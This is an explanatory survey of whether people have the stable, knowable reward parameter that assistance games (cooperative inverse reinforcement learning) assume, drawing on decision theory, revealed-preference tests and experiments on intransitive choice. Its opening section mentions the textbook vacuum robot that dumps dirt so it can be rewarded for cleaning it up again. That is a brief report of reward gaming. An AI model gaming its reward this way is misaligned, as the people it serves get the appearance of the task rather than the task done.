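# Do humans have a stable reward function that assistance games can infer?

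## What does an assistance game assume about the person it helps?

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a machine that helps a person while it is still unsure what that person wants. Both pursue the person's goal, but only the person knows what it is, so the machine has to infer it from what the person does. Computer scientists developed the model because people are bad at writing down their goals in a form that a machine can safely follow. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), whose definition later work builds on, repeats a textbook example of a vacuum robot that is rewarded for cleaning up dirt and so does best by dumping the dirt and cleaning it up again. A machine that is uncertain about the goal has reason to watch the person, ask questions and accept correction. Some of the same researchers extended this argument to letting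 the person turn the machine off in a follow-up, the off-switch game.

The hidden goal is called θ (theta), the reward parameter, which is a number or set of numbers that determines how good each outcome is for the person. Whether real people have anything like this is disputed, and psychologists and economists were collecting evidence on it decades before anyone proposed assistance games. How that evidence bears on the model depends on what the model assumes about the person, which is more than the phrase "what the person wants" suggests.

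### Inferring a reward function from behaviour

Assistance games grew out of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to maximise its total reward over time. A reward function determines this reward by giving a number to each state of the world and each action in it. The reward function for chess is easy to write, with 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) points out that it is not easy to write one for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg.

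In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), someone who is good at a task performs it, and an algorithm searches for a reward function that would make their behaviour the best possible. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) formulated the problem this way and assumed that the behaviour was optimal. The method can work at a very large scale. Rawat and Rust describe a project that used 110 million Google Maps trips to fit a function with 360 million parameters, covering the trade-offs travellers make between traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. It improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

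Even so, a good fit is weaker evidence than it seems that travellers have the inferred reward function. Many reward functions make the same behaviour optimal (one that rewards every action equally makes any behaviour optimal), and the algorithm returns a best-fitting function whether or not the travellers had a reward function.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues objected that inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) treats the human as an expert who does the task as though nobody were watching. Making a cup of coffee quickly and in silence is a poor way to teach a robot to make coffee. A person who wanted help would explain the steps and show the robot where the spare coffee is, and the robot would ask what the button with the steam symbol does. To allow for this, they made the robot a player in the game instead of a passive observer.

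### The parts of the game

A cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) game, which is the same thing as an assistance game, has two players, a human and a robot, and these parts:

- a set of world states, S;
- a set of actions for the human and another for the robot;
- a transition rule, which gives the probability of each next state from the current state and both players' actions;
- a set Θ of possible reward parameters;
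- a reward function R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which turns the state, the two actions and the parameter into one number that both players receive;
- a prior P₀, a probability distribution over the starting state and θ, which both players know;
- a discount factor between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

The game begins with a random draw of the starting state and θ from the prior. Only the human sees θ. At each step, the human and the robot both see the current state, act, see each other's action, and receive the same reward.

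The paper defines Θ as a set of "possible static reward parameters", which only the human observes. "Static" means that θ has no time index, so it stays fixed while the world state changes from step to step. Because θ is drawn before play, neither player's actions can alter it. The human learns θ at the start, without effort or error.

These conditions make the mathematics manageable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that finding the best pair of strategies reduces to a planning problem for a single agent, in which only θ is hidden. To act optimally, the robot then needs only the state of the world and its belief, meaning the probabilities it currently gives to the members of Θ. It therefore represents the person only as a probability distribution over reward functions.

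### Paperclips and staples

In the paper's example, a human and a robot make office supplies. The human values p paperclips and q staples at θp + (1 − θ)q, where θ is between 0 and 1. At θ = 0.5 she values the two equally, and at θ = 0.9 she values one paperclip as much as nine staples. Before she moves, the robot treats every value of θ as equally likely. She makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each, and then the robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

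The robot does best by acting as if θ equalled the average of its current belief. It makes 90 staples if that average is below 4/9, 90 paperclips if it is above 5/9, and 50 of each in between. Suppose the robot knows that the human makes two staples when θ is below 1/3, one of each when θ is between 1/3 and 2/3, and two paperclips otherwise. When it sees two staples, it rules out every value from 1/3 upwards, which leaves an average of 1/6. On that estimate, 90 staples are worth 75 and the mixed batch is worth 50, so the robot makes staples.

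Now suppose a human makes whatever is worth most on her own turn. Two paperclips are worth 2θ to her, two staples are worth 2(1 − θ), and one of each is always worth 1. One of the matching pairs is worth more than the mixed pair unless θ is exactly 0.5, where all three tie. So she makes the mixed pair only at θ = 0.5, and a robot that expects this will respond to two staples by making 90 more. If her θ is 0.49, that is a bad result, since 90 staples are worth 45.9 to her and the mixed batch is worth 50.

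She can do better by looking ahead to the robot's reply:

| The human makes | The robot replies with | Total worth to the human |
|---|---|---|
| two paperclips | 90 paperclips | 92θ |
| one of each | 50 of each | 51 |
| two staples | 90 staples | 92(1 − θ) |

The mixed pair is best when 51 is at least as large as both 92θ and 92(1 − θ), which holds for θ from 41/92 to 51/92, or roughly 0.45 to 0.55. At θ = 0.49, the human loses 0.02 in reward on her own turn but gains 4.1 on the robot's, so the shared reward alone gives her an incentive to teach.

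To follow this strategy, though, she has to know which side of 41/92 her θ falls on and predict what the robot will infer. A person who cannot tell whether her θ is 0.43 or 0.46 cannot follow it exactly, although a mistake so close to the boundary would reduce her reward only slightly.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested teaching in simulation, with a robot that had to learn which parts of a grid carried reward. Across 500 random values of θ, the robot came closer to the reward it could have earned by knowing θ when it learned from demonstrations designed to teach than when it learned from expert demonstrations. The "human" in these trials was an algorithm that was given θ. The trials therefore measured how well teaching works when the teacher has a θ, but didn't test whether people have one.

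### Allowing for mistakes

Real people slip. If the robot assumes a perfect human, one slip can do permanent damage: the true value of θ gets probability zero, and no later evidence can raise a zero. The usual remedy is Boltzmann rationality, the assumption that people choose better options more often, with probability proportional to the exponential of the option's value. In symbols, the probability of choosing option c is

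P(c | θ) = exp(β · r(c; θ)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′; θ))

where r(c; θ) is the reward of c and the sum runs over every option c′ on offer. The number β measures how rational the person is. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she comes closer to always choosing the best.

When the office worker chooses alone on her own turn with θ = 0.6, two paperclips are worth 1.2 to her, one of each is worth 1, and two staples are worth 0.8. She makes these choices about 40, 33 and 27 per cent of the time if β = 1, and about 87, 12 and under 2 per cent of the time if β = 10. To infer θ, the robot multiplies its prior probability for each value of θ by the probability that the same formula gives the observed choice under that value. How much it infers from one choice depends on β. If she makes two staples, the odds of θ = 0.4 against θ = 0.6 rise by a factor of about 1.5 when β is 1 and about 55 when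 β is 10.

Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, calls the Boltzmann formula the "default model of stochastic choice" in reinforcement learning. Part of its appeal is convenience, since one number, β, covers every degree of carelessness. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, show that it also applies to many kinds of evidence, including demonstrations, comparisons between two options, physical corrections and switching a robot off. They justify the formula by assuming only that a person's choices come, on average, within some margin of the best available reward. The Boltzmann distribution is the one that adds the least information beyond that assumption, and a wider margin gives a lower β.

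Economists derive the same formula for a person who makes no mistakes. In the derivation that Rawat and Rust set out, every option carries a small extra reward or penalty that varies from occasion to occasion, which the person sees and the observer does not. She always picks the best option, but if these shocks follow a Gumbel (extreme value) distribution, her choices look to the observer exactly like Boltzmann noise. Here the variation is part of what the person wants at that moment, rather than error around a stable reward. Both explanations predict the same frequencies for a single choice of this kind, so the frequencies cannot show which one is true.

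The formula also assumes that the odds of choosing one option over another depend only on the difference in their values, regardless of what other options are available. Pitis derives the formula from this condition and the condition that better options are more likely to be chosen. He proposes both as rules for how an artificial agent should choose, and notes that the first fails when options resemble each other. For example, suppose a commuter values car and bus equally and takes each half the time. If a second bus is added that differs only in colour, the formula cuts the car's share from a half to a third, but we wouldn't expect a real commuter to drive less because of the new bus.

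### Four claims about the person

"The human has a stable reward function" sounds like one assumption. The definition of the game packs at least four into it.

1. *A reward function exists at a given moment.* The draw from the prior always yields some θ. For the office worker this means that, before anyone asks, there is a fact about how many staples a paperclip is worth to her. Economists would say that her preferences must meet conditions such as completeness and transitivity.
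2. *It is the same across contexts.* One θ governs her choices in every state. This leaves room for wanting coffee in the morning and not at night, because the time of day can be part of the state. It rules out a change in her trade-offs because the robot worded a question differently.
3. *It is the same over time.* θ is static, so she cannot come to care more about staples during the game, whether by herself or because the robot keeps making them.
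4. *She knows it, or at least acts on it.* Her strategy takes θ as an input. In *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019), the diagram of a CIRL game has no arrow from past rewards to the human's next action, because a human who knows θ has nothing to learn from them.

The claims can fail separately, and the robot's problem depends on which one fails. Someone who is still discovering which films she likes may have settled tastes but not fully know them, which violates the claim about self-knowledge. The robot could still infer the right θ if it had a good enough theory of her mistakes. Someone whose tastes drift has a θ at each moment, and the robot has to keep up with the changes or decide whether her present or her future tastes should count.

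If no θ exists even at a given moment, the robot's uncertainty does not help. Its probabilities over the members of Θ always add up to one, so it cannot represent the possibility that none of them is true. *The Specification Trap* (2025) draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin to argue that if some human values cannot be measured against each other, the "true utility function" that an assistance game tries to estimate does not exist. Boltzmann rationality does not solve this problem, because it loosens only the link between θ and behaviour and still assumes that θ exists.

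### The assumption in 2026

Recent work has relaxed some of these assumptions and kept others. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that the person already acts well on her reward. Instead, she learns by experience while an observer tries to infer her reward. If the observer can assume only that her average shortfall shrinks towards zero, it can learn to match her best action but cannot learn how much better that action is than the others. If her choices follow the Boltzmann formula with an estimate that converges on the truth, it can recover the values as well. Both cases still assume one fixed true reward function, R*.

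Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, let the human's reward parameter change from round to round. The human privately sees the current value each time, and the paper's algorithms approach about 63 per cent of the reward that the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. But the whole sequence of preferences must be set before play starts. The researchers also prove basic limits on what an assistant can learn when preferences may respond to earlier rounds, so the guarantee doesn't cover a person whose tastes shift because of the assistant.

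Other new algorithms keep the original arrangement. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026) gives the human a private θ and a Boltzmann choice rule, and studies when one well-chosen action is enough to reveal θ. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies the game to assistants that run on language models. Here θ is a description of the user's intent in ordinary words, and the assistant asks a question only when the answer is likely to be useful enough to justify asking. On a household planning benchmark, it satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of preferences, against 44 per cent for a system specially trained to ask questions, while asking about a fifth as many questions. The user was a language model with θ written into its instructions, so here too the experimenters supplied θ.

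The habit extends well beyond assistance games. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 papers from 2016 to 2024 on aligning AI with human values. Of these, 79 per cent neither defined nor described values, 82 per cent used preferences as a stand-in for them, and 87 per cent relied on some form of utility maximisation. The sample grew from four papers on training language models with human feedback and similar methods, so the results apply more to that tradition than to CIRL. The review also classed 53 per cent of the papers as treating values as static. That figure is uncertain because pairs of readers agreed on the question only 51 per cent of the time, and papers that did not explain changes in values were counted as treating them as static.

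## When can choices be described by a reward function at all?

A person has a reward function, even for a moment, only if her preferences have a certain structure. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out which preferences fit a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a number so that preferred outcomes get higher numbers. Economists later found a version of the result that applies to actual purchases, and computer scientists have worked out what further conditions a reward function requires. If a person's preferences break these conditions, no value of θ describes them exactly, however closely the robot watches her.

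### Four conditions on preferences

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem has four conditions on preferences over lotteries, which are options whose outcomes have known probabilities. A sure thing counts as a lottery with one outcome.

The first is completeness, which means that, given any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone who can stay in a democracy, where she is at severe risk of poverty, or emigrate to a country where she would have material security but no political freedom. She may have no ranking of the two. That differs from indifference, which is a judgement that they are equally good.

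Transitivity requires that if she likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, then she likes C at least as much as A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes a car buyer who attends to a different feature in each comparison. She might prefer B to A because it is faster, C to B because it is safer, and A to C because it is better looking. Each preference sounds sensible, but no three numbers can match all of them. (Theorists often add that a trader could make money by leading her round the loop.)

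Continuity requires that if option B is worse than A but better than C, there is some probability at which a person is indifferent between having B for certain and gambling on A or C. Someone who says that no risk of death, however small, is worth taking for $10 violates it. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the same person would probably cross a street to pick up a $10 note, which carries a small risk of death. So people may violate continuity more often in what they say than in what they do.

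Independence requires a person to ignore whatever two options have in common. The economist Maurice Allais produced the best-known violation in the 1950s. In one version, a person chooses between $2,400 for certain and a draw from 100 tickets, of which 33 pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. Many people take the certain $2,400. Both options pay $2,400 on those 66 tickets. Now suppose the 66 tickets pay nothing under either option, which leaves a choice between a 34% chance of $2,400 and a 33% chance of $2,500. Many people now choose the chance of $2,500. The change affected both options equally, so independence forbids the switch. People will pay more to remove the last bit of risk from a near-certainty than to remove the same amount from a long shot.

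If a person's preferences meet all four conditions, there is a utility function such that she always prefers the option with the higher expected utility, which is the average of the outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities. Conversely, anyone who chooses by expected utility meets the conditions.

The numbers come from her attitudes to risk. Suppose she ranks a holiday in Cardiff above one in Bangkok, and Bangkok above Amsterdam. We can assign 0 to Amsterdam and 1 to Cardiff. If she is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a gamble with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, Bangkok gets 0.75. Assigning 1 to Amsterdam and 5 to Cardiff instead would put Bangkok at 4 and describe the same choices. The theorem fixes the numbers except for the zero point and the unit, as with a temperature scale.

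An assistance robot needs to know how much better one outcome is than another, because a ranking alone doesn't determine what it should do when it is unsure. An even chance of outcomes worth 2 or 4 averages 3, which beats an even chance of 0 or 5, which averages 2.5. If the 5 becomes a 10, the ranking of the four outcomes stays the same, but the second gamble now averages 5 and wins. The robot that makes paperclips and staples averages in this way over θ, the unknown parameter of the human's reward function.

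### A summary of choices, or their cause

The theorem shows that suitable numbers exist, but not that they correspond to anything in the person. The utility function could be read as a summary of what she chooses or would choose, as a curve can summarize a set of data points. It could also be read as a description of something in her that causes those choices.

Economists who work with "revealed preferences" treat a preference as just a disposition to choose, so completeness holds automatically, since a person who must choose will pick something. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers and decision theorists instead think of a preference as a judgement that explains the choice. On that view, completeness is open to doubt, because a person can pick an option without judging it better than or equal to the alternatives.

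Even if a person's preferences meet the conditions, this does not show that a reward function causes their choices. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, if the preferences fit someone who maximises expected utility and whose beliefs obey the laws of probability, they also fit someone whose beliefs break those laws and who follows a different rule. The preferences alone do not show which description is right. Meacham and Weisberg conclude in *Rejecting Representationalism* that representation theorems cannot tell us what a person's degrees of belief and utilities are.

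An assistance robot has to act in situations the person has not yet faced, so a reward function that only summarises her past choices is not enough. For example, the robot sees the office worker make two staples and has to decide whether to make 90 more. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of a person who buys ten apples and then two oranges. One utility function that fits her behaviour values an apple above an orange. Another assigns 1 to exactly that sequence of purchases and 0 to every other. Both fit perfectly, but the second is useless for predicting what she will buy next week. To favour the first, the robot has to assume that whatever led her to buy apples will still influence her next week.

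An assistance game therefore needs only a weak form of the causal reading. Any process that keeps producing the same trade-offs in new situations would do, even if the brain does not explicitly represent θ.

This need for prediction also limits a common defence of the four conditions, which is to describe the outcomes in more detail. The economists Loomes and Sugden suggest that outcomes include feelings such as disappointment. Winning nothing after turning down a certain $2,400 is then a different outcome from winning nothing in a gamble that was unlikely to win, and the Allais choices no longer violate independence. The philosopher John Broome worried that if theorists may redescribe outcomes at will, any preferences satisfy the conditions, which then have no content. His answer is to treat two outcomes as different only when they differ in a way that justifies preferring one to the other.

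Each added distinction between outcomes also makes prediction harder for a robot, because what it learned about the old outcome may not apply to the new ones. If "this car, compared with a faster one" and "this car, compared with a safer one" are separate outcomes, the buyer's preferences no longer form a loop. But the robot can then infer little from her past choices about what she will choose when the dealer shows her a fourth car.

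### Testing a list of purchases

Nobody can observe a person's preferences over every possible lottery, but a theorem that the economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 needs only a finite list of purchases and the prices at the time. Suppose a shopper buys one bundle of goods when she could have had another for the same money or less. Her choice reveals that she likes the first at least as much as the second, and that she likes it more if the second was cheaper. Afriat showed that a utility function that rises with the quantity of each good can explain the whole list if and only if these comparisons never form a loop in which she likes at least one bundle more than the next. Economists call this condition the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP). Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) survey the work that followed Afriat's theorem in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*.

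Consider a shopper who has 10 to spend each week on tea and coffee:

| | Price of tea | Price of coffee | She buys | She spends | Cost of the other week's bundle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 tea, 4 coffee | 10 | 8 |
| Week 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 tea, 2 coffee | 10 | 8 |

In week 1 she could have bought the week 2 bundle of 4 tea and 2 coffee for 8 and spent the remaining 2 on another coffee. If more is better, that would have been better than the week 2 bundle alone. She chose 2 tea and 4 coffee instead, so the week 1 bundle must have a higher utility than the week 2 bundle. The same reasoning applied to week 2 shows that the week 1 bundle must have a lower utility. No utility function that rises with quantity can satisfy both conditions.

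Without the condition that more is better, some utility function would fit every possible list of purchases. Dziewulski and colleagues note that a constant function does, because someone who is indifferent between all bundles might buy anything.

The critical cost efficiency index, also Afriat's idea, measures how far a list falls short. It loosens the test by counting a purchase as evidence against another bundle only if that bundle would have cost no more than a fraction e of what the shopper spent. The index is the upper limit of the values of e, up to 1, for which the contradictions disappear. At e = 0.9, each week's purchase still counts as evidence against the other week's bundle, because that bundle costs 8 and the cutoff is 9. Below e = 0.8, neither purchase counts against the other bundle, so the index is 0.8.

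Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*, interpret the shortfall as wasted money. An index of 0.8 means that some utility function can explain the purchases if she wasted up to about 20 per cent of her budget, and that none can with appreciably less waste. One such function here is the lower of two totals, tea plus twice the coffee and twice the tea plus the coffee. It gives both bundles a utility of 8, which she could have reached in either week by spending 8 instead of 10.

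Afriat's test can find that a person's purchases are inconsistent with maximizing a utility function, unlike the inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) method that produced the Google Maps reward function, which could not return a negative answer. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) uses the theorem both to run this test and, if the purchases contain no forbidden loop, to construct a utility function that explains them. That function only ranks the options, and any transformation that preserves the ranking fits equally well, so a robot that has to average over uncertain outcomes needs further evidence.

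A good score can also mean little. If prices never change, every list of purchases passes. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) warns that the index can even equal 1 when the list contains a contradiction. Suppose that in week 2 the shopper had spent only 8, on 3 tea and 2 coffee. Her week 1 bundle would also have cost exactly 8 that week, and in week 1 the new bundle would have cost 7, so the two purchases still contradict each other. But lowering e even slightly removes the week 2 comparison, so the index is 1.

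### Why rewards that add up over time ask for more

Afriat's test does not check how a consumer spreads her purchases across weeks. Polisson and Quah describe a consumer who buys one unit of each of two goods when each costs 1, and two of each when each costs 2. She passes the test, although buying the same bundles in the opposite order would have cost 8 in total instead of 10. She may have wanted more during a festival, when prices happened to be high.

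A utility function can assign a number to a whole history directly, so it can take account of how the parts fit together. A reward function assigns a number to each step, and the value of a history is the discounted sum of these rewards. Researchers call a reward function Markov if each reward depends only on the current state and action.

A preference for keeping promises can be described by a utility function over histories, but not by rewards for each step if the state doesn't record whether a promise was made. For example, a woman may or may not promise a colleague on Monday that she will write a report by Friday. On Friday she either writes it or rests, and she prefers to write it if she promised and to rest if she didn't. A utility function over histories could assign 3 to promising and writing, 2 to not promising and resting, 1 to writing without a promise, and 0 to breaking the promise.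 If each step has its own reward instead, and Friday's state records only that it is Friday, Monday's reward is the same whether she later writes or rests, so it can't affect her choice on Friday. Writing would have to earn more than resting if she promised and less if she didn't, but Friday's rewards are the same in both cases.

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) considered three ways of saying what someone wants from an agent: a set of acceptable ways of behaving, a ranking of ways of behaving, and a ranking of sequences of events. For each, they proved that there are cases no Markov reward function can express.

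One of their examples is an agent on a grid that should always move in the same direction, no matter which. Similarly, a writer may accept either British or American spelling throughout a document, but not a mixture. If both consistent styles earn the highest possible total reward, then both spellings must be optimal at each word, because the reward there doesn't depend on earlier words. A document that mixes them therefore earns just as much. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives the general rule that a set of behaviours is exactly the optimal set for some Markov reward if and only if it consists of every behaviour that picks, in each state, from a fixed list of actions allowed there.

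Abel and colleagues also checked how common the problem is. They generated random sets of acceptable behaviours in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and ran an algorithm that finds a suitable reward function or reports that none exists. In nearly every setting, some sets had none, and the share with a suitable function fell as the acceptable behaviours became less alike. Because the sets were random and not based on human wishes, these shares don't measure how often people's goals would lack a suitable function. They also found that a goal can have a suitable reward function in each of several environments but no single function that works in all of them, even when the environments differ only in what the actions lead to. This result bears more directly on the idea of one θ for every context.

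Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, proved exactly when preferences over whole histories match a sum of rewards. If the reward may depend on everything that has happened so far, the four von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions are enough, because the reward for each step can be whatever that step adds to the utility of the history. For a Markov reward, one more condition is both necessary and sufficient. Putting the same first step in front of two histories must multiply the strength of the preference between them by a factor from 0 to 1 that depends only on that step, so the step can weaken or erase the preference but not reverse it. A promise reverses the preference between writing and resting, so it breaks this condition. In an assistance game the factor must also be the same for every step, because the game has a single fixed discount.

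The usual fix is to add the missing history to the state, for instance by recording on Friday whether a promise is outstanding. This works, but the designer has to know in advance which parts of the past matter to the person, and the state grows quickly. Ten promises that may each be open or closed make 1,024 combinations. The Markov limit is therefore mainly a problem for the model's designer, and a woman who wants to keep her promises may still have coherent preferences.

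Bowling and colleagues also address the evidence that people behave irrationally. They reply that a person's goals are different from how the person pursues them, and that their proof presumes goals that can be expressed rationally. The theorem therefore leaves open whether human goals meet the five conditions.

### Preferences with gaps

Adding to the state does not help when the person has no ranking to express. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call it a preferential gap when she neither prefers one of two options to the other nor likes them equally.

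A gap in someone's preferences can look like indifference, but a small improvement to one option shows the difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Jane, an electrician who has hardly considered a career as a singer or an astronaut. She prefers neither career to the other, but she would rather be a singer with a $100 bonus than a singer without one. If she were indifferent between the two careers, she would prefer singing with the bonus to being an astronaut, but she doesn't.

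No assignment of numbers can reproduce this pattern. Any two numbers are either equal or one is larger, so if Jane prefers neither career, singing and space travel must get the same number. The bonus makes singing's number larger, so Jane should now prefer singing, but she does not. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that a reward function can encode only goals that involve no incomparable options.

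Boltzmann rationality, which lets people choose worse options some of the time, does not remove the conflict. Suppose that Jane picks each career half the time when made to choose, and picks singing with the bonus over singing without it 98 per cent of the time. The formula then assigns the two careers equal value, so it predicts that she will also choose singing with the bonus over space travel 98 per cent of the time. If she instead picks each of those two options about half the time, no value of the rationality parameter β fits all three results.

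Treating each of Jane's choices as a preference, as an economist might, makes her preferences complete, because she always picks something, but it could also make them intransitive. She may pick singing over space travel on one occasion, and space travel over singing with the bonus on another. Since she also prefers singing with the bonus to singing without it, her preferences would then form a loop.

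Another reply is that gaps in someone's preferences are harmless as long as they could be filled without contradiction. Most decision theorists, following the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, require only this of a rational person. Jane meets the requirement, since a firm preference for either career would not conflict with her existing ones. The philosopher Warren Quinn's "self-torturer" does not. He wears a device with settings from 0 to 1,000 and receives $10,000 for each step up. He can't feel the difference made by any single step, so he prefers every next setting to the last, but he would never choose the agony of 1,000 over the comfort of 0. He would have to give up some of these preferences to have a utility function.

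However, Jane's missing ranking of the two careers can be filled in many ways, each giving a different utility function, and her existing preferences do not favour one over another. If a robot settles on a single function, it adds a ranking she never made, and no further observation of her present preferences could show that ranking to be right. Some theorists avoid this arbitrary choice by representing a person like Jane with a set of utility functions.

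## Do people's choices follow one consistent ranking?

Researchers have tested these conditions on real choices since the 1950s, and they have argued longest about transitivity. People often answer differently when they face the same choice twice, so a loop in someone's answers may come from a loop in her preferences or from noise, such as slips and lapses of attention. Much of the dispute has been about how to tell the two apart.

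### Loops or noise

In 1969 the psychologist Amos Tversky designed five gambles meant to elicit circular preferences. Each offered a chance at a single prize, with smaller prizes having better odds. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, repeated the experiment with updated prizes, from a 7 in 24 chance of $28.00 to an 11 in 24 chance of $22.40. A person may ignore the small difference in odds between neighbouring gambles and take the bigger prize, but take the likelier prize when choosing between the first and last gambles, whose odds clearly differ. She would then prefer each gamble to the next one, but the last gamble to the first.

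Tversky screened 18 volunteers, kept the eight who seemed prone to circular preferences, and offered them every pair of gambles 20 times. He treated the gamble a person chose more than half the time as the one they preferred. Under weak stochastic transitivity, someone who usually picks x over y and y over z should also usually pick x over z. Some participants violated this condition, and Tversky concluded that people can have intransitive preferences. Iverson and Falmagne reanalysed his data in 1985 with a more suitable statistical test and found that only one violation remained significant. Regenwetter and colleagues counted more than 600 citations of Tversky's paper over 20 years but fewer than 25 of the reanalysis.

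Regenwetter and colleagues also argued that the condition itself is misleading. They describe a professor who is offered two meeting places at a time by a student and always picks the one nearer to her last class. She teaches in a different building on each of three days, so her ranking of the places is ABC on one day, BCA on another and CAB on the third. Over many weeks, she picks A over B, B over C, and C over A two-thirds of the time each. Her majority choices form a loop, although she follows a sensible ranking every day.

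Someone who always follows some ranking, but may switch between rankings, has to satisfy a different condition, the triangle inequality. If P(x, y) is the share of times she picks x over y, then

P(x, y) + P(y, z) − P(x, z) ≤ 1

The professor only just satisfies it, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. A person who picks x over y 90 per cent of the time and y over z 90 per cent of the time must pick x over z at least 80 per cent of the time. She can rank z above x only when she also ranks y above x or z above y. Each of those happens 10 per cent of the time, so she ranks z above x at most 20 per cent of the time.

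By this test there was little evidence of intransitivity. Six of Tversky's eight participants had choice frequencies that broke the inequality, but only one did so by more than chance could explain. Regenwetter and colleagues also checked 107 datasets that other researchers had pooled across participants. Four broke the inequality significantly, about as many as chance alone would produce. In their own experiment, 18 unscreened students chose between gambles from three sets, seeing each pair 20 times. One student broke the inequality significantly, in two of the three sets. The test detected about 77 per cent of simulated violations, so it was reasonably sensitive.

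This defence of transitivity does not give an assistance game the single fixed θ it needs, because a person whose ranking changes between choices has different reward functions at different times. If the changes follow something the robot can observe, such as where the professor has been teaching, the designer can add it to the state. Otherwise the robot has to treat the changes as random shocks, as economists do when they derive the Boltzmann formula, and assume that the average is a good guide to what she wants.

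Pooling different people's answers can create loops in the same way. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) re-examines an experiment with 17 snacks, in which the group's choices between Fruit Snacks, M&M's and KitKat broke weak stochastic transitivity. Differences in taste between people are enough to explain the violations.

Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, agreed that the evidence for intransitivity was weak, but pointed out that the triangle inequality can miss loops. Suppose someone makes all three choices among A, B and C in each of 100 blocks of trials. In 66 blocks she picks A over B, B over C and C over A. In the other 34 she makes the opposite choices. Her answers form a loop in every block, yet across all the blocks she picks A over B 66 per cent of the time, B over C 66 per cent and A over C 34 per cent, which satisfies the inequality.

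Birnbaum therefore looks at which answers a person gives together. In his model, a person's true preferences stay fixed within a block, whether or not they contain loops, but she sometimes answers by mistake. The researcher estimates how often she does so by showing her the same pair twice within a block. If she makes a mistake with probability e, her two answers disagree with probability 2e(1 − e), so disagreement in 18 per cent of blocks implies an error rate of 10 per cent. The researcher can then check whether mistakes at that rate could account for the loops. Nobody can do this for Tversky's participants, because the surviving records don't show which answers came from the same block.

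### Using response times

Choice frequencies alone cannot settle whether people's preferences are transitive, because suitably lopsided noise can make transitive preferences produce a loop in the frequencies. In *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024) also used response times. Psychologists have repeatedly found that people are faster and make fewer mistakes when a choice is easy. Choices that go against a person's real preference should therefore tend to be slow, and loops that come from noise should usually contain at least one slow choice.

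One study reanalysed two experiments in which people repeatedly chose between gambles similar to Tversky's. In one, 60 people made 960 choices each, and in the other, 30 people made 200 choices each in a brain scanner. The rough first count was of violations of weak stochastic transitivity. A choice counted as fast if the person's average time on it was below their median time for all choices. Many of the violations contained only fast choices, and noise does not easily explain such violations.

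Their stricter measure uses the full distribution of response times. It compares how often the person has chosen x and y within one second, within two seconds, and so on for every possible cutoff. If x is never behind y and is ahead at some cutoffs, the person prefers x to y. The researchers prove that this holds for any form of noise, provided that the noise averages out to zero and that a stronger preference produces a quicker answer. If x is ahead at some cutoffs and y at others, the method can't determine which the person prefers. A loop counts as genuine only if the method reveals a preference for every pair in it.

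One participant in the scanner experiment chose a 41 per cent chance of $400 over a 38 per cent chance of $425 in 65 per cent of trials, and chose the $425 gamble over a 35 per cent chance of $450 in 90 per cent. But she chose the $450 gamble over the $400 one in 60 per cent. This loop counts as evidence against one consistent ranking because the more popular option was ahead at every stopping time in all three pairs. Another participant had a similar loop, with frequencies of 55, 80 and 60 per cent, but it does not count because in one pair the less popular option was ahead at some stopping times.

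| | 60-person experiment | 30-person experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Rough count: violations as a share of all possible cycles | 20.56% | 15.42% |
| Share of those violations with only fast choices | 54.38% | 90.25% |
| Possible cycles in which the method reveals every preference | 20.82% | 54.25% |
| Stricter measure: genuine loops as a share of the cycles in the row above | 19.24% | 13.83% |

The rough count and the stricter measure give similar percentages, but these are shares of different totals. Multiplying the averages in the last two rows suggests that proven loops make up about 4 per cent of all possible cycles in the larger experiment and 7 or 8 per cent in the smaller one. The true shares may be higher, because the method leaves many cycles undecided. People also varied widely, with genuine loops making up from none to half of a person's decided cycles in the smaller experiment.

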